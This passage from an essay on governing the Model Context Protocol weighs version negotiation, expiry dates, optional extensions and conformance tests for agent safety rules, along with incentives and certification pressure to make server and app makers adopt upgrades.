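Designers know more about these mechanisms than about agent-specific dangers, because they can draw on experience with TLS, QUIC and decades of other protocols. MCP now has some form of all four. Clients name a revision in every request, and Model Context Protocol reports how SDKs score on tests for two revisions. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, a summary of the release, adds that new features can start as optional extensions and never have to join the core.

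Expiry dates suit old methods better than safety rules. If a safety rule lapses unless somebody renews it, users can lose protection because a committee was too busy to act. A fixed review date prompts the same reconsideration, but the rule stays in force if the review doesn't happen.

Conformance tests also can't show whether a rule works, only whether software follows it. A server could have implemented Dynamic Client Registration exactly as the standard allowed and still accepted any return address. Researchers found that weakness by testing real servers. By Collingridge's definition, a corrigible interface also needs people who look for failures and a place to report them.

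Suppose the four mechanisms cut the cost of adding a rule later from 10 to 3, and the cost of replacing a wrong rule from 20 to 6. The table shows how sure designers would have to be about a particular rule before acting now had a lower expected cost than waiting.

| | Hard to change | Easy to change |
|---|---|---|
| Users already suffer harm worth 5 | 44% | 36% |
| No harm yet | 55% | 67% |

When users are already being harmed, making rules easier to change is a reason to act sooner, because it reduces the loss from a wrong guess from 26 to 12. When no harm has appeared, it is a reason to wait, because adding the rule later is easy. Leaving most rules open is therefore good advice for dangers nobody has seen yet, but poor advice for stolen tokens and forged logins, which attackers already use.

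Croy objects to the whole approach because corrigibility costs money, and early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. For protocols, people can now estimate the cost at least roughly. Apify spent several weeks building support for two revisions, and most other servers get that support from an SDK. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on future mistakes.

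Making an interface easy to change also makes its safety rules easy to weaken. A company that finds a confirmation step annoying can try to weaken it through the same proposals, revisions and notice periods that others would use to strengthen it. This adds to the worry about how much power MCP's two Lead Maintainers hold.

### When nobody gains from upgrading

Making change easier doesn't give anyone a reason to change. Morabito and Tatipamula recall the Mirai botnet, a network of insecure cameras and video recorders that attackers took over and used to attack other targets. A hijacked camera could keep recording, and most of the harm fell on strangers, so its owner had little reason to pay for a safer one. Cheaper updates would have helped only if owners wanted to install them.

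The same could happen with a rule that every agent must attach an identifier to its actions, so that anyone harmed can trace the agent. The app's maker would pay for this, but the benefit would go to people outside the app. The maker might even end up worse off, since an identifier makes it easier to bring complaints.

None of the four mechanisms solves this. With version negotiation, an app that lacks the identifier can still connect to servers under an older revision. App makers can easily ignore an optional extension. An expiry date removes the old method from the specification, but servers can keep accepting it, as many did with export encryption. A conformance test can reveal that the identifier is missing, if somebody runs it, but it can't make the app's maker add it. Good compatibility may even slow the change, as the perfect converter did in the worked example.

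Somebody therefore has to put pressure on those who don't upgrade, as browser makers did when they began to warn people about unencrypted websites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools that scan and certify MCP servers, warnings in the official SDKs when an agent connects to an unverified server, and certification requirements for critical servers, set by large companies or governments. The makers of the biggest AI applications could probably do the most. If they refused servers that ignored a rule, server owners would have a reason of their own to follow it. This would work less well for rules that bind the applications themselves, because the companies would be policing their own products.

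Bucknall and colleagues add that such measures work only once the specification defines the secure method, which hasn't happened for many critical security features. A government can't require a tracing identifier that has no agreed format. So where a rule mainly protects outsiders, designers have a reason to write it early as an optional extension with a test, even if nobody uses it at first, because a buyer or regulator would then have something definite to demand.

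For machines that stay in service for decades, the best time to demand upgradable software is before the sale. A hospital can refuse to buy an insulin pump that lacks secure updates or a way to replace its communication software. Once the pump is in use, the hospital has much less influence over the manufacturer, which may have stopped supporting the pump by then.
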